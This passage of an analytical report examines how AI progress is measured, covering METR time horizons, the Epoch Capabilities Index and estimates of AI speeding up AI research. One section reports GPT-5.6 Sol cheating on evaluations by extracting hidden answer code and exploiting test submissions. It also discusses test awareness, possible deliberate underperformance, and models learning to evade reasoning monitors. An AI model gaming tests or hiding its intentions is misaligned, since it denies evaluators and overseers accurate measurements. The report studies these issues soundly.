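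With so little data at the long end, a model can get a longer headline (50%) horizon by failing a few easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the fitting procedure accounts for these failures by making the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

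A handful of tasks can affect the estimate just as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on a few public research-engineering problems. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on these problems, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem in general, so METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how noisy a small test is.

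The human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length most for the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although METR is very unsure of the size of this effect. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, even though a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that including the failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

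The same reanalysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions it used. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every model's horizon would rise by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as big as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the post-2023 pace, that would change the date at which models reach any given length by only about five months.

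The slope is less reliable if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the long tasks have no human times, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that better contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, though only METR has the data to check this. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and recent progress has been faster than the chart shows.

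The logarithmic scale also implies that each doubling is an equal step, which isn't quite right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models with a more flexible curve. It found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but do get harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it, so some of the rapid growth between them may have needed less improvement than the chart suggests. The finding doesn't explain the growth after that, when models were past this range.

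The last source of error is missing models. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 there as recent models without an estimate. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR publishes an estimate only if the model is public and METR is confident in the number. A gap after the latest point on the chart may just mean that METR hasn't had time to evaluate newer models, or that the newest model was too hard to measure.

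### Cheating, and recognising a test

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also too hard to measure, in its case because it cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put an exploit into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

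METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

The lowest number probably underestimates the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest number overestimates its ability, since finding the answer key doesn't show that a model can do the work. METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the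 best existing models. That was sensible for a risk assessment, but a judgment based partly on the trend can't count as new evidence for it.

A reader's simplest protection is to compare the horizon when cheating counts as success with the horizon when it counts as failure. If the two figures are close, cheating hardly matters. If METR or a company gives only one figure, it should at least say how many successes it rejected and who checked them. Undetected cheating inflates the horizon, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so it is safer to compare two models if both had the same instructions.

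A model that recognizes it is being tested could bias the result in either direction, and this is harder to spot. It might deliberately do badly, which would make its measured horizon too short, or behave more carefully than it does in ordinary use, which could make the horizon too long. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and reported "substantial situational awareness". This doesn't prove that the model held back, and METR didn't say that it had.

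The best available check is to read what the model writes while it works. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and turned up many cases of cheating. But this check only works if the written reasoning is candid. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on how their reasoning looks, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR also warned that if future models show far less bad behaviour, they may only have learned to evade detection, so a falling cheating rate is good news only if evaluators could still have seen the cheating.

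### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Even with these corrections, a time horizon measured on METR's tasks would not apply directly to somebody's job. The contractors and the models both start a task knowing nothing about the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the code would often need less time. Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR found in its original paper that models do worse on messier tasks, and later found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

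SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests, but software maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions because of poor code quality or because they broke the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If the same share applied to the model in the worked example above, its 77% success rate on one-hour tasks would mean that only about 38% of its attempts were good enough to use. Some of the rest might need only a little tidying, and maintainers reject people's work as well, but the gap between passing a test and being useful is still large.

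Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The time a task takes a human doesn't always predict how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although higher-paying jobs should generally take longer.

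The open-ended tasks in the November update were meant to measure some of what the older tasks leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgement, the number that would matter most for predicting when AI can run its own research.

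*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most damaging comparison, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to put the 80% horizon on the companies' real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The longer figures were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the next section covers, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

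If the horizon on real work were always one-thirtieth of the horizon on METR's tasks, it would follow the same trend about five doublings later, which is less than two years at the post-2023 pace. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which is a bigger problem for METR's chart than a constant gap. It would mean that the horizon on real work follows a different trend, and the doubling time on METR's tasks, however robust, would be little guide to how fast it grows. Four months of data from one company can't establish this, but OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the same figures for another year.

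### Reading the chart near its ceiling

When a model solves nearly all of a test, its horizon is most safely read as a rough lower limit for similar tasks. Mythos Preview belonged at or beyond the top of METR's range, but the chart couldn't show whether it was slightly better than Opus 4.6 or many months ahead. METR advises against paying attention to whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record, and near the top of the range even a doubling may be noise.

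The long-run slope is more reliable because it is based on horizons that range from seconds to hours. One model with an uncertain horizon barely changes a seven-year trend, but it can easily change a six-month trend, which may be based on only two or three models, all near the top of the range. A claim that progress has recently sped up therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim that it has been exponential since 2019. Epoch AI's analysis of several other measures is one place to look for that evidence.

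The 80% horizon is also worth checking. For Opus 4.6 it was only a little over an hour, and METR has many more tasks and more reliable human times for tasks of that length than for longer ones. The same two numbers, h and β, determine both horizons, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. An improvement on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% figure. But if both horizons rise together, the model is probably getting better at ordinary tasks as well as at a few very hard ones.

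METR's results for individual tasks can still show progress once the average has stopped being informative. A model that used to solve a 20-hour task once in eight attempts and now solves it every time has improved, regardless of the fitted curve. Testing the same models on old and new tasks can also show how much of a change in the estimates comes from the tasks, as when METR re-estimated 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1. Until a similar set of models has results on both the old and new tasks, the step from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours to GPT-6 Astra at a work week is a poor basis for calculating a doubling time.

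## Combining many benchmarks into one score

In 2026, frontier models outgrew METR's tasks and other benchmarks too. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years and some within months, so no single test can show how fast models have improved since 2022. One way around this is to combine many tests, so that harder ones can still measure progress after easier ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with dozens of benchmarks. The index gives good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but much weaker evidence about what any particular model can do at work.

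### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark is informative about a model only if the model gets some of it right and some of it wrong. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores that low could hardly show which model was best. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so the test could not show how much better its successor might be.

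GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). So Anthropic's model was ahead on the same setup, and comparing 100% with 79% would have put the two models in the wrong order. The adapted setup is still useful for showing what a model can do with good support.

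Safeguards can change a score too. Evaluators who tested Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal if a question was flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that they could count this as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded the fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its combined index, so part of its score for Fable 5 came from the older model.

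Even with a consistent setup, percentages measure progress unevenly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That is a large improvement on one test, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone how it compares with the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because GPT-4 would have scored close to zero.

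### How the index works

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

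expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Turning the formula round gives the capability that a score p implies:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Scores near the ceiling are hard to use because a small change in score implies a large change in capability. With a steepness of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.4 points of capability, but going from 98% to 99% takes 7 points. Near the top, a few badly written questions can therefore shift the capability estimate by as much as months of progress would.

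You can also use the formula to compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose Model A took only an easy test and scored 60%, while Model B took only a hard test and scored 40%. Model M took both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Both tests have a steepness of 0.1.

M scored 80% on the easy test, so its capability is 13.9 points above that test's difficulty (ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1 = 13.9). It scored 20% on the hard test, so it is 13.9 points below that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 27.7 points harder than the easy one, allowing for rounding. A is 4.1 points above the easy test's difficulty and B is 4.1 points below the hard test's, so B is about 20 points more capable than A (27.7 − 4.1 − 4.1), despite its lower percentage.

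Nobody knows the steepness of a test in advance, so the fitting procedure has to estimate every C, D and α together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a Bayesian model that gives a range of plausible values for each capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in scores isn't built into the method.

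### What one point means

The formula doesn't determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every α. Epoch AI therefore chose fixed values for two models, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that these two values have no uncertainty as a result, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

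One point is thus a twentieth of the gap between a model from June 2024 and one from August 2025. At the pace of frontier models since late 2024, it represents just under four weeks of progress. How much a point raises a model's percentage score depends on the benchmark. The original ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty in the index (145.4), but ARC-AGI is steeper (0.21 versus 0.08). Near 50%, one point of capability raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 2 on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, or less than a year at the recent pace, and about 35 points on WeirdML, or two and a half years. A steeper benchmark is therefore better at separating similar models, but it saturates sooner.

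According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. Other quantities needn't rise in step with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. That ratio may differ for models 15 points higher, which is a reason to be careful with the conversion behind Naam's comparison of METR's chart with real work.

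A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164, so a software company choosing between the two should look at the software score.

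### The change of pace in 2024

To look for a trend break, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and picked out the 17 models that had set a new record by the end of 2025. It fitted a straight line to their scores, then a line with one bend, which fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

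A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra parameters and give lower scores to better models. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight line. These differences favour the bend by about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its pace doubled in April.

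The early scores are the weakest part of this analysis. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval from 115 to 133, which spans about two years of progress at the earlier pace. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* thought it was a mistake to exclude models from before 2023, as is usually done, because including older, saturated tests would show whether the method can outlast today's tests. The extended analysis partly addresses this concern, since adding older models barely changed the rankings. The largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 97th to 102nd.

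Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration. When they tested their method on simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a twofold acceleration within two or three months if all the models sped up. But when nothing had changed, it still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

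By September 2026 Epoch AI had a simpler description of the change, based on reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Since then the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models up to February 2025. The reasoning line also starts nearly five points higher, about nine months of progress at the slower pace. A bent line has no jump, so it has to start climbing faster earlier to reach the same height, which probably helps explain why the estimated bend came five months before the first reasoning models.

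### A line, a bend or something steeper

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applies a tougher test, because it judges each curve by how well it predicts later results. It uses four measures:

| Measure | What it is based on | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks | Strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | METR's tasks, mostly in software | Strong |
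| Combined maths index | Individual questions from FrontierMath and several other maths tests | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no external tools | None |

Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a possible bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far its predictions missed over the next six months, then added the next result and repeated. A curve with needless bends may fit past data closely, but it will usually predict badly. To check how easily the best predictor could change, Epoch AI reran the comparison, leaving out one result or one short stretch of data at a time. Any curve that beat the best predictor in at least 5% of these trials remained a candidate.

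On the three measures that showed acceleration, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper also fit well, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate. The choice between them matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply that the recent pace will continue, whereas an exponential curve implies that each year will bring more progress than the last.

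Epoch AI was also cautious about the cause, because over the same few months companies started having models write out their reasoning, using more computation for each answer, and doing more reinforcement learning. It also didn't conclude that progress had sped up in every area. Programming and mathematics have checkable answers, which suits reinforcement learning, and companies have worked on them deliberately. WeirdML's strict limits on attempts and tools may explain why the analysis found no speed-up there, but the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed one.

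The three positive results are not fully independent. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined include FrontierMath and other tests from the maths index, and the time horizon and the ECI both depend heavily on coding. The results are better read as strong evidence about mathematics and software than as three separate confirmations of a general acceleration.

### The line since 2024

All this evidence concerns a break in 2024. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 show no obvious second one among public models, as these record-setting reasoning models illustrate:

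| Model | Release date | ECI (90% interval) | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 162.0 |

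Epoch AI fitted the line to these models, so they should lie close to it. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because it wasn't used in the fit. Its score of 166 was almost exactly what the line predicted for September.

Shortly before that, a reader could have seen a slowdown in the same chart. No model in the data had beaten Fable 5 since June, and by the start of September the line was more than two points above its score. Gaps like this are normal. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

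The ECI covers only models with enough published scores, so it could miss a more recent acceleration inside a company. Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes internal models and points to a second break in late 2025, which a later section examines.

### Errors that a combined score can hide

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. In a combined index, one model's contaminated score can distort comparisons between other models. Suppose that Model M in the worked example scored 80% on the easy test because it had seen some of the answers, and would otherwise have scored 60%. B's actual lead over A would then be about 10 points, not 20. Real data include many linking models, so one contaminated score distorts the results less. But the index uses only each model's average score on each benchmark, so it can't be used to detect whether a model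 did suspiciously well on leaked questions. The best check is to compare results on public questions with results on similar private ones.

A company can also train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark itself. The model does improve, but perhaps only at that kind of problem. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks that AI companies had reported scores on with ten that they hadn't. Models seemed more capable on the reported ones, by two or three months' progress, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences as large. This is mildly reassuring, though a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train towards benchmarks more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than the index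 suggests.

Developers may also publish only their best results. To limit the effect of this, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. It recalculates the whole index as it adds benchmarks and models, so a model's score can change without any new results for that model. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in the data for the 2024 trend break and 153.3 in the data from September 2026. A one-point difference between scores from different dates therefore means very little.

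A high score can also hide how often a model fails at easy things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The difference matters most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

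Leading the index doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Fluke, jump or trend break

A surprising new result may be a fluke, which disappears when someone repeats the test or tries others. It may be a jump, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. Or it may be a trend break. A reader with access to public scores can tell these apart fairly well, given time:

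1. Write down what the old trend predicts before looking at the new score. For mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's line gave 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. A score of 170 would have been a record, but no reason to change the trend.
2. Check that the new model had the same scaffolding, computation and number of attempts as the earlier ones, and that the evaluators treated refusals the same way. If the result vanishes under the standard setup, it says little about the trend.
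3. Look at other tests, especially private ones and ones the developer didn't advertise. A large gain on a single benchmark suggests specialisation or contamination.
4. Follow the next three or four record-setting models and measure how far each is above the old line. After a jump, the distance stays about the same. After a trend break in the upward direction, it keeps growing.
5. Fit a straight line, a line with a jump and a line with a bend to the earlier results, and compare how well they predict the later ones. Repeat this with each model left out in turn. If leaving out one model changes the winner, it is too early to decide.

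A jump of seven points would show up immediately, because it would put a model above Epoch AI's interval. A trend break would take longer to see. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best models would take about five months to rise above the interval. Collecting the three or four new records in step 4 would take roughly as long, since records have come about every seven weeks since late 2024.

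## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

If the pace of AI progress doubled, the Epoch Capabilities Index would take about five months to show it. Measuring how much AI helps AI researchers, one possible cause of such a change, might reveal it sooner. These measurements might also help correct forecasts that simply extend a past trend, which will underestimate progress if each model helps its developers build the next one faster.

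How much AI speeds up AI research depends on whether it keeps getting more useful to researchers. If AI made researchers twice as productive and then stopped getting more useful, progress would continue at a faster but steady rate. If AI kept getting more useful, progress would keep accelerating. Experts who met in July 2025 at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely a dramatic speed-up is, and some saw AI as just another research tool. But CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise".

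### Four numbers that people confuse

An engineer who says that AI makes everything four times faster could be talking about several things, and the differences between them are large:

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | How much more code each person produces | 8 times |
| Labour uplift | How much more useful work each person gets done | 2.8 times |
| Speed of methods | How much faster a company finds compute multipliers | 1.7 times |
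| Acceleration | How much faster models improve overall | 1.4 times |

The example assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that labour and research compute matter equally for finding better methods, and that growth in training compute supplies 40% of normal progress. All three are guesses, but with other plausible values each number is still smaller than the one above it. A company could truthfully announce that it was producing eight times as much code while its models were improving only 40% faster.

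### Trials that developers avoid

The most direct way to measure a speed-up is a randomised trial. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects for $150 an hour. Each developer described a task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for it, and the developer recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

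That result describes the models of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now. The gap between belief and measurement matters more today, because most later evidence depends on what people believe.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less. The interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result ruled out a slowdown.

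METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven would take 10 hours each without AI and 9.5 with it, and the other three would take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI would save 44% of the total time, but if the developer leaves the last three out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. The more useful AI becomes, the more tasks people will leave out, so trials of this kind could miss a rapid improvement.

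It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks, and trials that forbid some developers to use AI at all. The last design would stop people from picking their tasks, but AI enthusiasts would be even less likely to sign up.

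### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The medians were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, for three questions about the value of their work. For one of these, METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. For another, it asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

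METR had expected value to rise less than speed. When a task becomes quick, people do it even if it isn't very important. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. Without AI, the researcher would probably have skipped the dashboard, and the project would have been little worse off.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen users of AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in 2025.

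Survey respondents also estimated a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The March 2025 estimate seems to conflict with METR's original trial, which found a slowdown in the same period, though the two groups did different kinds of work. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is still informative if people exaggerate by a similar factor every year, but less so if they exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive.

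AI companies have used weaker surveys to support important safety claims. Anthropic relied partly on one in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In its original review of that report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Its surveys for the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards had fewer than 20 respondents each, so a single answer made up more than 5% of the total.

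METR also objected to the argument itself, which overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that came out after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic's March 2026 poll, where the median answer was fourfold output, was better because it had 130 respondents and asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards. METR recommends also asking about value and putting the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a team's results more soberly than the people who produced them.

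### What eight times as much code is worth

The amount of code AI writes is easier to measure than its value. In a June 2026 blog post covered by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described Anthropic's own automation. Anthropic reported that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

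Kwa (2026), an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, tries to work out the true gain from the number of lines. The simplest version uses this formula:

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output increased, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI, and U is the labour uplift. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

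Extra code might be useless if researchers can't think of more experiments to run, so Kwa varied how easily it can substitute for other work. For most plausible values, the estimate stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. It varied little because code output rose eightfold, which suggests that researchers found the extra code worth having. If code were worthless without a matching amount of other work, sensible researchers would have spent less of their time coding once it became quick, and their code output could at most have doubled.

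The share of time spent coding makes more difference. Kwa used 50% throughout but acknowledged substantial uncertainty. A share of 30% would give a labour uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

AI may also need more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, which would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa also built a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. That version gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction for extra lines, and 1.8 to 2.1 with it.

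But wordiness can't easily explain the recent growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of it, to 5.8 times in the following quarter. The newer models would have had to be far wordier than their predecessors, and Kwa saw no sign that they were.

Much of the new code may also be barely useful, and this is harder to rule out. Kwa's colleagues at METR had used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check, and to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depended on one another. The model accounts for some of this, but it assumes that people divide their time sensibly, and they may write too much code with AI because it can be fun. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. If AI also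 made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

Lines of code are a poor measure of how well AI can choose experiments, which may matter more in the long run. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

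Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful, provided the judge didn't just prefer newer models' style. Progress has been much faster where the goal is fixed. When Anthropic asked its models to make a small training program run faster, Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

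Some academics were unimpressed by Anthropic's account as a whole. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". But commercial motives don't explain away the rise in code output.

### From labour uplift to overall progress

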